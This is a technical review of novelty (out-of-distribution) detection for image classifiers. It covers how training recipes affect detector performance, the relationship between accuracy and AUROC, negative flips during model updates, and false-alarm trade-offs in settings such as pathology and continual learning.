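Standard benchmarks provide little information about small, specialized datasets. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The novel inputs were cars, textures and flowers. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Training | Extra images | Balanced accuracy | Cars, AUROC | Textures, AUROC | Flowers, AUROC |
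|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, softmax score | none | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| separate yes/no output per class | none | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| background class | outliers | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | outliers | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| energy fine-tuning | outliers | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | unlabelled mix | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |

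Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give known images low energy and outliers high energy. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, although Shah describes the method as preserving it. With 3,135 test images, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of roughly half a point, and Shah gives no spread between runs. This evidence suggests a small loss, but differences of a few tenths of a point in the table could be noise.

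The improvement on flowers looks enormous partly because the baseline is so weak. Shah elsewhere gives the softmax score an AUROC of 58% on flowers, almost exactly 100% minus the table's figure, so one of the two probably has the sign of the score reversed. More importantly, a nearest-neighbour distance on the ordinary network's features reached 81% without changing accuracy. Energy fine-tuning beats that detector by 14 points on flowers but lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

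Shah excludes the background class from the ranking because it relies on labelled outliers. This is hard to justify, since Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning train on the same 1,600 outliers and also use the fact that they are labelled as outliers. The near-perfect scores still warrant caution, because every known image is a close view of an apple leaf, while the outliers and all three test sets show other things. Shah didn't test on an unfamiliar leaf disease, which would be much harder to detect.

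The experiments also show how easily poor settings can lower accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training with outliers from the start, but this method didn't converge stably on this smaller dataset, so Shah fine-tuned the ordinary classifier instead. WOODS, which learns from an unlabelled mixture of known and novel images, uses penalty weights that adjust themselves during training. In the first attempts, one weight grew out of control and validation accuracy fell by 20%. After Shah slowed the adjustment, relaxed one constraint and capped the weights, the final accuracy of WOODS was only 1.8 points below that of the ordinary network.

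## Does a more accurate classifier reject novelty better?

A score-only detector cannot change a classifier's accuracy, but the training methods engineers use to raise accuracy can change how well the detector works, because they alter the features and logits the detector uses. Some researchers have found that accuracy and novelty detection improve together, while others have found accurate networks on which many detectors do badly.

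### A better-trained baseline

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers tended to reject novelty better. They trained a small convolutional network on some classes of each dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. They compared ordinary training, scored by top softmax probability, with two versions of ARPL, the method based on reciprocal points. Across these datasets and methods, ID accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

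Part of that correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling the two would produce a correlation even if raising accuracy on either one did not improve detection.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the known classes fixed. Vaze and colleagues took networks from several families, all trained to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet categories. The "hard" set is close to the known classes in ImageNet's category tree, and the "easy" set is far from them. The correlation between accuracy and novelty rejection was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, but those networks differ mainly in depth, so the result may not hold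 when the accuracy gain comes from better training instead of a bigger network.

The most direct evidence comes from changing how the classifier is trained. Vaze and colleagues trained the small network for longer, with stronger augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the true class with a slightly lower one. The table shows AUROC, and its last column is the average over all six of their benchmarks.

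| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax score, earlier published result | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| softmax score, improved training | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| maximum logit, improved training | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |
| ARPL with generated samples, original training | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| ARPL with generated samples, improved training | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

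Better training accounts for about 14 of the baseline's 16-point gain, and switching to the maximum logit accounts for the rest. With the same improved training, ARPL and the maximum logit are practically tied, so most of ARPL's apparent lead over the old baseline came from differences in training. The gain was large partly because the 2018 baseline figures were weak, so an operator whose classifier is already well trained can't expect another 14 points.

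Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers. With unlimited data, minimizing cross-entropy produces a calibrated classifier, so a network with lower test error should be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better warning of errors. The argument is weaker for novelty, because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. A perfectly calibrated mosquito classifier could still identify an unknown species as a known one with 99% probability.

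### 525 ImageNet classifiers

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested the relation on 525 publicly available networks, mostly with the softmax score. They built a separate test for each network, because a class that is hard for one may be easy for another. They took ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 known classes and removed any that overlapped with a known class, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known. They then measured the network's average confidence on 150 images from each remaining category, sorted the categories by that confidence, and formed eleven groups of increasing difficulty. They used 50 other images per category for the test.

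Every network failed on the hardest categories. For example, the viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is a known class, and all 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Accuracy was the best single predictor of detection, with a rank correlation of 0.65. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks on the two measures.) Among the 20% most accurate networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. A narrower range of accuracies weakens almost any correlation, so this drop alone doesn't show that accuracy stops helping.

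Galil and colleagues also measured how well each network's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. This measure's correlation with novelty detection was stronger among the most accurate fifth of networks (0.54 to 0.77) than across all networks (0.4 to 0.5). Between two highly accurate classifiers, the one whose confidence better separates its right answers from its mistakes is therefore more likely to detect novelty well.

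Replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit made detection worse for most of the networks, but improved it by 10.6% for the best network, a large vision transformer.

### What accuracy adds by arithmetic

AUROC can rise with accuracy even if the network gets no better at recognizing novelty. Let a be the ID accuracy. A random known input is correctly classified with probability a, so

AUROC = a · A_right + (1 − a) · A_wrong,

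where A_right compares novel inputs only with correctly classified known ones, and A_wrong only with misclassified known ones. Suppose A_right is 90% and A_wrong is 50%. With an accuracy of 70%, the AUROC is 78%. With an accuracy of 95%, it is 88%, although neither component has changed.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, found that many detectors behave much like this example. They trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on data with wrong labels. Some of the wrong labels came from human annotators, and others were added at random at the same rates, from 9% to 40%. They applied 20 post-hoc detectors to each classifier. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points.

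The softmax score had the strongest correlation with accuracy, but its median A_wrong was about 50%, so it separated misclassified known images from novel ones no better than chance. Only four detectors, all of which use features, had a median A_wrong of at least 60%: two Mahalanobis scores, ViM, and GRAM, which checks whether the correlations among activations in each layer stay within the range seen in training. A_wrong hardly depended on accuracy for any detector, with rank correlations below 0.2. The softmax score therefore looked better with more accurate classifiers partly because they misclassified fewer known images, which it can't separate from novel ones.

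Krumpl and colleagues report the same components for ImageNet networks. The last column follows from the formula.

| Score | Right vs wrong known inputs, AUROC | A_right | A_wrong | AUROC gained per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% | 0.23 points |
| k-nearest neighbour | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% | 0.05 points |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% | 0.00 points |

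The softmax score confuses the classifier's mistakes with novel inputs because it is good at finding those mistakes. GRAM does not detect mistakes, so its AUROC does not improve when the classifier makes fewer. The softmax score's A_wrong is well above chance on these networks, which suggests that the near-random results of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues are partly due to their noisy labels and smaller datasets.

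Whether this confusion is a fault depends on what the operator wants. Rejecting a mosquito of a known species prevents an error if the classifier would have mislabelled it. But it also sends the expert a specimen that isn't new, and it doesn't show how the system handles a new species.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

A small network and a large one differ in much more than accuracy, so Krumpl and colleagues used a single architecture, ResNet-50, and a single training set, ImageNet. Their 56 networks differ only in how they were trained, and none was trained specifically to detect novelty. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight novel datasets, ranging from SSB-hard, the hard set of Vaze and colleagues, to handwritten digits and synthetic images. They retuned each detector's settings for each network, so the comparison doesn't depend on defaults chosen for ordinary training.

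Detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, and over the whole range it was 0.04. The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all detectors and novel datasets.

| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial, strongest setting | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% |
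| stylized images only | 60.22% | 84.65% | 47.16% |
| adversarial, with alterations set to zero | 75.90% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| timm A2 | 79.86% | 86.74% | 55.11% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

Most of the rise comes from adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Stronger alterations lower accuracy and also push the logits closer together, which makes detection worse. Low accuracy alone doesn't necessarily worsen detection. The network trained only on stylized images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture, is more than 20 points less accurate than the TorchVision 2 network, but its average AUROC is 10 points higher.

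Krumpl and colleagues call the decline above the baseline slight, but the correlation of −0.08 probably understates it. That figure appears to pool individual results from all detectors and novel datasets, and the large differences among detectors and datasets pull it towards zero. Ranking the 26 networks above the baseline by average AUROC instead gives a correlation with accuracy of about −0.5. Even so, higher accuracy does not itself cause the decline. MixUp and AugMix produce almost equally accurate networks, but their average AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. AugMix, which improved both measures in OpenOOD, again detects novelty well.

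The change in the number of mistakes can't explain the decline either, because raising accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% should by itself add about one point to the softmax score's AUROC. A_right and A_wrong must therefore get worse, and Krumpl and colleagues found that both follow the same rise and fall.

They also tested calibration as an alternative predictor. Calibration error had an overall rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, almost entirely because of the adversarially trained networks. The other groups showed little or no relation, which counts against calibration as a general explanation.

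### Why MixUp and CutMix hurt some detectors

MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label according to the area each image covers. The TorchVision 2 recipe, from a public library of trained networks, combines both with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over time.

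All three replace certain labels with softer ones, and a softer label limits how far the logits should spread. If the target for the true class y is t and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally, cross-entropy is lowest when

z_y − z_j = log [t(K − 1) / (1 − t)] for every other class j.

With 1,000 classes and a target of 90%, the best gap is 9.1. With a target of 100%, as in ordinary training, a larger gap is always better. Soft labels therefore weaken the pressure that gives known images unusually large logits. This may contribute to the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LogitNorm also limits the logits during training and improved detection on CIFAR-10.

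Krumpl and colleagues looked for the cause in the penultimate features. The features became progressively more compressed from the original network through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. They varied less from image to image, and the feature vectors became shorter. The share of activations close to zero was more than 100 times as large in the TorchVision 2 network as in the original. The maximum logits of known and novel images then overlapped more. The next table shows FPR95 with iNaturalist photographs as the novel inputs.

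| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| original | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

The new training recipes change the activation pattern that ReAct relies on, so clipping no longer separates known inputs from novel ones. On the TorchVision 2 network, ReAct does worse than the maximum logit, which it was supposed to improve on.

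Detectors that use distances or broader statistics of the features degraded less. Compared with the original network, AUROC fell by an average of 1.7 points across the recipes for GRAM and 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. K-nearest neighbour and relative Mahalanobis distance were also comparatively stable.

Stable detectors were not always the best. SCALE, which depends on how activation is distributed among the features, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors (5.2, compared with 6.5 for GRAM), even though its results varied a lot between networks. But this average over 56 recipes is little help to an operator with one network, because SCALE's result on that network could be excellent or mediocre.

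The guarantee that a score-only detector preserves accuracy therefore applies only to adding it to a given network. Replacing the original ResNet-50 with the TorchVision 2 version raises accuracy by 4.7 points. If the operator keeps ReAct as the detector and resets the threshold to accept 95% of known images, the system wrongly accepts almost nine in ten iNaturalist photographs, up from about one in six, and this increase would not show in the accuracy figures.

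### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different kinds of networks, over different ranges of accuracy, with different detectors.

| Study | Networks | Main differences between networks | Detectors | Correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet test | several families | architecture and size | simple confidence score | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| Galil and colleagues | 525 | architecture, size and training | mainly softmax | 0.65 |
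| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 396 | architecture, dataset and label errors | 20 | strongest for softmax, weaker for feature-based scores |
| Krumpl and colleagues | 56 | training recipe only | 21 | 0.04 |

A larger network can learn richer features that improve both classification and novelty detection, so studies that vary network size are likely to find agreement between the two. The label-noise study covers networks that bad labels had made less accurate, which correspond to the rising part of the curve in Krumpl and colleagues' results. Vaze and colleagues' improved training included label smoothing and strong augmentation, as the TorchVision 2 recipe does, but their baseline was poorly trained and so had much more to gain. Using the softmax score also makes agreement more likely, because that score benefits most from fewer mistakes.

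The correlation can persist even when the architecture is fixed. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, examined 296 vision transformers of one basic size. Among the ViT-B/16 networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with the maximum logit's performance on NINCO, the hand-picked near-OOD set. Stronger augmentation tended to improve both.

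Results were very different when the same networks were tested with Mahalanobis distance on simple synthetic images such as noise. Some of the most accurate networks wrongly accepted more than 65% of these images. Among networks first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the result often depended on the learning rate in the final training stage. At the lower rate, most had an FPR95 near zero on the synthetic images, but at three times that rate, all had an FPR95 of at least 30%. The networks that failed included some of the most accurate in the study, at over 84%, while some with accuracies around 79% did almost perfectly. Müller and Hein suspect that the lower rate better preserves the arrangement of the features from the first stage.

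Wang and colleagues compared OOD detection with open-set recognition and built a large-scale benchmark meant to separate the two problems more clearly. Outlier Exposure had been the best method on the standard benchmarks but performed poorly on this one, while scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector did consistently well. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the study also found a negative correlation between accuracy and open-set performance at this scale. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the correlation to a narrow selection of networks, which centred on training with outliers and left out the low accuracies where detection improves.

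How well length-sensitive scores work may also depend on the training recipe. The maximum logit is one such score, since longer features generally produce larger logits. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 all shorten the features, and the maximum logit performed worse with each of them.

### Feature geometry and the best score

If training affects detectors through the features, measurements of the features should predict which detectors do well. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tests this with 22 detection scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. It measures neural collapse in each network in eight ways, including how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely the class means align with the last layer's weights.

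The analysis then compares networks in pairs. Networks with similar geometry also tend to have similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. The correlations are still 0.32 to 0.59 after controlling for performance on known inputs, so geometry provides information about detectors beyond what accuracy provides.

In the convolutional networks, whose features had strongly collapsed, the energy score and maximum logit did best on near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD inputs, the best scores compared features with class directions, class boundaries or stored training features. In the fine-tuned vision transformers, whose features had collapsed much less, the best scores included ViM and others that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

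These are correlations, and the experiments did not vary the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed. A stricter test was whether a network's geometry could be used to choose detection scores for it without any novel images. A simple model was trained on VGG-13 networks, which are convolutional, to predict which scores tend to succeed with which geometry. It was then used to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best of all 22 scores. Part of that advantage comes from having eight attempts, but random shortlists of the same length did worse than the model's. The advantage did not carry over to less similar networks, and on 47 ImageNet models a random shortlist did about as well.

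## Which detector can be added to a model already in use?

An operator with a working classifier can add novelty detection in six ways. The table orders them by how much the operator must change or build. The first four do not change any predicted label, provided the system takes its labels from the original logits.

| Option | Access needed | What to validate again |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the outputs | class probabilities, or logits for the maximum-logit and energy scores | threshold and coverage |
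| Score on the features | penultimate features, usually also for a sample of training inputs | threshold, coverage, memory and running time |
| Edited activations, for the score only | penultimate features and last-layer weights | the same, and that no label has changed |
| Separate detector | the inputs, known training images and often outliers | the new detector, its threshold and its running time |
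| Fine-tuning | the network's weights and labelled training data | accuracy, individual predictions, probabilities and the detector |
| Full retraining | all the training data and the training procedure | everything |

The choice often depends on which parts of the model the operator can access. A vendor's classifier may return only probabilities. The energy score can't be computed from these because it depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. The operator can still use the top probability as a novelty score or put a separate detector in front of the classifier.

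Every detector needs a threshold, and the operator should set it on known inputs from the place where the system runs. The sample can't be too small, because even with 1,000 known images and a target of rejecting 5%, sampling error alone is about 0.7 percentage points.

### A separate detector beside the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, built a separate detector called ProoD. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that an image is known. ProoD combines it with the classifier's softmax probabilities p_k(x) for K classes:

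q_k(x) = d(x) p_k(x) + (1 − d(x))/K.

The largest q_k is the novelty score. When d(x) is above zero, the formula multiplies all the class probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so their order can't change. With three classes, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and d = 0.4 become 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24.

ProoD's main purpose is to resist an attacker who slightly alters a novel image to make the classifier confident. For each training outlier, ProoD computes an upper limit on d over all images whose pixel values differ from the outlier's by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowers this limit. Since no p_k can exceed 1, a low d also limits the combined probability. With ten classes and d at most 0.2 for all these images, no alteration of that size can raise the top combined probability above 28%.

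The main version of ProoD requires training a new classifier around the finished discriminator. Its accuracy was 94.99% on CIFAR-10 and 77.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.01% and 77.38% for an ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues suggest a second version, which attaches the discriminator to a finished classifier, for deployed systems that are impractical to retrain. They tested it on a classifier of ImageNet animals already trained with Outlier Exposure. Adding the discriminator left accuracy at 97.10% and AUROC on flower photographs at 96.9%. Attacks on the flower photographs lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.2% without the discriminator, but no attack of the permitted size could lower it below 50.1% with the discriminator attached.

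The discriminator is a poor detector by itself. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, its AUROC on house numbers was 72.6%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary network's top probability. Adding one to an ordinary classifier should therefore protect against manipulated images but improve detection only a little on natural ones. The discriminator takes up 11 megabytes, less than a third of the classifier's size, but training it took about 16 hours for CIFAR and 44 for the ImageNet animals on a single graphics processor. Training also requires a collection of outlier images.

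### Why equal accuracy doesn't make a new model a safe replacement

Fine-tuning and retraining both produce a new classifier, and it can make new mistakes even if it makes no more of them. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old model labelled it correctly and the new one doesn't. A positive flip is the reverse. Average accuracy shows only the difference between the two:

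change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips.

The table gives the share of test images that were negative flips in five updates. The last two rows come from *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) and count only images from the original classes.

| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
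| ImageNet, same ResNet-18 trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 replaced by ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| iNaturalist, same pretrained network fine-tuned again | 40.69% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| ImageNet, classes added | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% |
| CIFAR-100, classes added | 33.27% | 40.40% | 14.04% |

In the first row, the new network makes only 25 more mistakes than the old one on 50,000 images, but it gets 3,220 images wrong that the old one got right, and about 3,195 right that the old one got wrong. The two networks share an architecture and a training set, but training starts from random weights, and many different sets of weights reach the same average error with mistakes on different images. Starting from the old network's weights doesn't prevent these differences, as Yan and colleagues found when they fine-tuned old models on new data.

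The new mistakes matter because people and software adapt to the old ones. Suppose a mosquito control programme has learned that its classifier confuses two species, so it sends specimens labelled as either one to an expert. A replacement with the same accuracy might separate those two well but confuse another pair that the programme doesn't send to an expert.

A rejection threshold won't reliably catch negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that these flips tended to have higher estimated uncertainty than other images, but the two groups overlapped. *ELODI* (2022), which presents a method for reducing flips, notes that they include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline cases. An update can also do damage that doesn't show up when only the labels are tested. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), a new model may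 still label an input correctly but lose the old model's robustness on it.

None of these updates added a novelty term, so they don't show how many flips such a term causes. But the causes of flips in ordinary retraining also apply to retraining with a novelty term. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers, it made 11 more mistakes on 10,000 images. That is a net figure, so the number of images that changed from right to wrong could be much larger.

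Focal distillation, the method of Yan and colleagues, can reduce negative flips by training the new network with a penalty for differences between its logits and the old network's. In their best setting, the penalty is six times as strong on training images that the old network labels correctly. The method cut negative flips in the first row from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rose slightly, to 30.47%.

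Adding classes causes more negative flips, partly because the new classes leave less room between the old ones. An operator whose detector keeps finding the same new species will eventually want to add it as a class. Ricci and colleagues add a constant to the new classes' logits during training and remove it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the old classes by a wider margin. They also train the network to imitate the old model and a second, independently trained model on inputs those models classify correctly. Negative flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.15% to about 6% on ImageNet.

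Before replacing a model, an operator can run the old and new models on the same labelled images and count the negative flips in each class, meaning the images that only the old model classifies correctly. If there are too many, the old model can keep assigning the labels while the new one supplies only the novelty score. This requires running both models on every input.

### False alarms and wrong labels

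A detector that leaves the classifier's labels unchanged can still refuse many known inputs. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs refuses 495 of the 9,900 known ones. With an FPR95 of 30%, the detector catches 70 of the 100 novel inputs. The expert therefore receives 565 inputs, 88% of which are false alarms.

A better detector hardly changes that percentage at the same threshold. Even if it caught all 100 novel inputs, 83% of the alarms would still be false, because it would still refuse 495 known inputs. A better detector helps by letting the operator loosen the threshold. Accepting 99% of known inputs would leave only 99 false alarms, and a good detector would still catch many of the novel inputs.

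The share of false alarms depends just as much on the proportion of inputs that are novel. If 10% of the inputs were novel, the original detector would refuse 450 known inputs and catch 700 novel ones, so 39% of its alarms would be false. If 0.1% were novel, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

A one-point loss of accuracy on the same 10,000 inputs means 99 more wrong labels. These are worse than false alarms in one respect, because the system returns most of them as ordinary answers that no expert sees. Suppose a training-time change lowers accuracy by one point but reduces FPR95 from 30% to 20%. It catches ten more novel inputs but adds 99 wrong labels, so it is worthwhile only if missing a novel input does about ten times as much harm as mislabelling a known one. If 10% of inputs were novel, it would catch 100 more and add 90 wrong labels, so it would be worthwhile even if the two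 harms were about equal.

The choice therefore depends on how common novel inputs are, how much work an expert's review takes, and how much harm a wrong label or a missed novelty does. Missing the arrival of a disease-carrying species could easily be ten times as bad as miscounting a familiar one for a mosquito programme, but the difference is probably smaller for an app that names garden insects.

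### Known inputs that look different

The false-alarm count is reliable only if known inputs keep resembling those the operator used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by adding three kinds of images to the known ImageNet test set: photographs with corruptions such as blur, images of the same classes in other styles, and newly collected photographs. All of these still count as known inputs.

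Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD ones. The classifier also did badly on the altered images, so some of the refusals prevented mistakes. Its accuracy on the mixed set was 54.4%, down from 76.2%. Krumpl and colleagues' figures imply that the softmax score loses about 0.23 points of AUROC for each point of accuracy lost. At that rate, the drop in accuracy would explain about five of the 15 points lost on near-OOD inputs.

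MOS, a training-time method that arranges the classes into groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, came from a network trained with AugMix and using SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with stored patterns for each class. SHE reached 61.2% with the ordinary network. Both improvements require a different network, and MOS lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points.

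An operator who keeps the old network can at least include blurred, dark and damaged examples when setting the threshold. That restores coverage of such inputs, but the detector will also accept more novel ones. A new camera or a change of lighting is a reason to check the threshold again, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Running time and memory

Zhang and colleagues also timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The top softmax probability, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's own running time. K-nearest neighbour, ASH, RotPred and CIDER were among the slow ones, and some methods took orders of magnitude longer. ASH was probably slow because of its implementation, since sorting 2,048 features takes little computation compared with running the network.

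A detector's memory use depends on what it must keep from the training set. A k-nearest-neighbour detector needs the feature vectors of all the training images whenever it runs, unless the operator stores only a sample. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, with 2,048 four-byte features each, these vectors take almost 10 gigabytes. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and the covariance matrix, which take about 25 megabytes.

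Stored features also create a privacy risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors such as k-nearest neighbour and SHE, which use representations of training images, are vulnerable to attacks that extract private information. A hospital might have to treat the stored features as patient data. Zhang and colleagues add that any detector gives attackers another component to target.

### A training-free detector for pathology slides

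The problem is severe in pathology, where a classifier may output only two or three diagnoses but a laboratory encounters hundreds. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called ZIO for this setting. ZIO uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on pathology images and text, which turns a slide or a phrase into a vector in a shared space.

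For each known diagnosis, ZIO averages the vectors of several phrases that name it and adds the vector of one example slide, with equal weight. The novelty score for a new slide is its highest cosine similarity to any of these combined vectors. ZIO involves no training and doesn't change the diagnostic classifier. The extra computation is tiny if that classifier already uses the same foundation model; otherwise, the laboratory has to run a second large network.

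Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides. Most of their experiments used the two most common types of lung cancer as the known classes. The table shows results for the whole-slide version of ZIO. Kahya and colleagues report only AUROC for the last two rows.

| Novel slides | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 98.9% | 4.9% |
| colon cancer | 98.7% | 6.4% |
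| pancreatic cancer | 96.6% | 18.9% |
| breast cancer | 95.1% | 25.1% |
| cancer of the uterus | 93.7% | 37.7% |
| benign lung conditions that resemble cancer | 97.3% | not given |
| rare lung cancers | 87.0% | not given |

ZIO outperformed all 40 existing detectors in a comparison that used the same foundation-model vectors. Mahalanobis distance, one of the 40, reached 91.1% for pancreatic cancer. The comparison may understate how well the existing detectors perform, because Kahya and colleagues reshaped each vector into a single-channel strip one pixel wide and ran those detectors on a ResNet-18, a network designed for images.

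For a laboratory that examines only lung tissue, the rare lung cancers are the most relevant test, and they gave the weakest result in the table. The figure for benign conditions may be too high because those slides came from a different collection than the known ones, so the detector could have responded partly to differences in preparation or scanning.

Results also depend on which example slide the laboratory picks. Over 30 random choices, the FPR95 for pancreatic cancer averaged 18.9%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. In a version of ZIO that works on small patches of each slide, using 50 examples per class instead of one raised the AUROC for pancreatic cancer from 96.5% to 98.4% and cut its standard deviation from 2.7 points to 0.4.

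### Detectors for models that keep changing

Some operators regularly update their classifier as new classes arrive, often without access to all the old training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested more than 450 combinations of update methods and detectors for such classifiers. They introduced the classes of CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 stages, and at each stage used images from the classes not yet introduced as novel inputs.

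The simplest scores, which use only the classifier's outputs, were the most reliable, including the top softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax did much worse with almost every update method. Each update shifts the network's features, so class averages computed before the update no longer match them. A detector that relies on such statistics needs recalibration after every update, whereas an output score needs only a new threshold.

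Gupta and colleagues also added training-time changes to several update methods. The table shows the effects, in points, with ten stages. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the classes seen so far, averaged over the stages, followed by the change in AUROC with the softmax score. PixMix augments the training data by blending photographs with fractal patterns.

| Update method | LogitNorm | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
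|---|---|---|---|
| train on all data so far | +0.1 / +1.4 | −3.7 / +2.4 | +1.0 / +2.0 |
| Replay: mix in some stored old images | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| BiC: also correct the bias towards recent classes | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL: label by the nearest class average | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER: enlarge the network at each stage | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

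LogitNorm barely affects accuracy when the network trains on all the data, but it lowers accuracy by 24 points when used with BiC. The effect of Outlier Exposure ranges from a gain of almost 7 points to a loss of almost 33. Some of the largest losses may come from settings that don't suit the combination, but an operator could have the same problem. A method's accuracy on a standard benchmark is a poor guide to its effect in an update procedure it wasn't designed for.

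Feature-based detectors may perform better than these results suggest for an operator who keeps all the training data. After each stage, Gupta and colleagues computed statistics for the new classes but didn't recompute those for the old classes, whose features had also changed. The operator can run the old images through the updated network and refit the detector from scratch.
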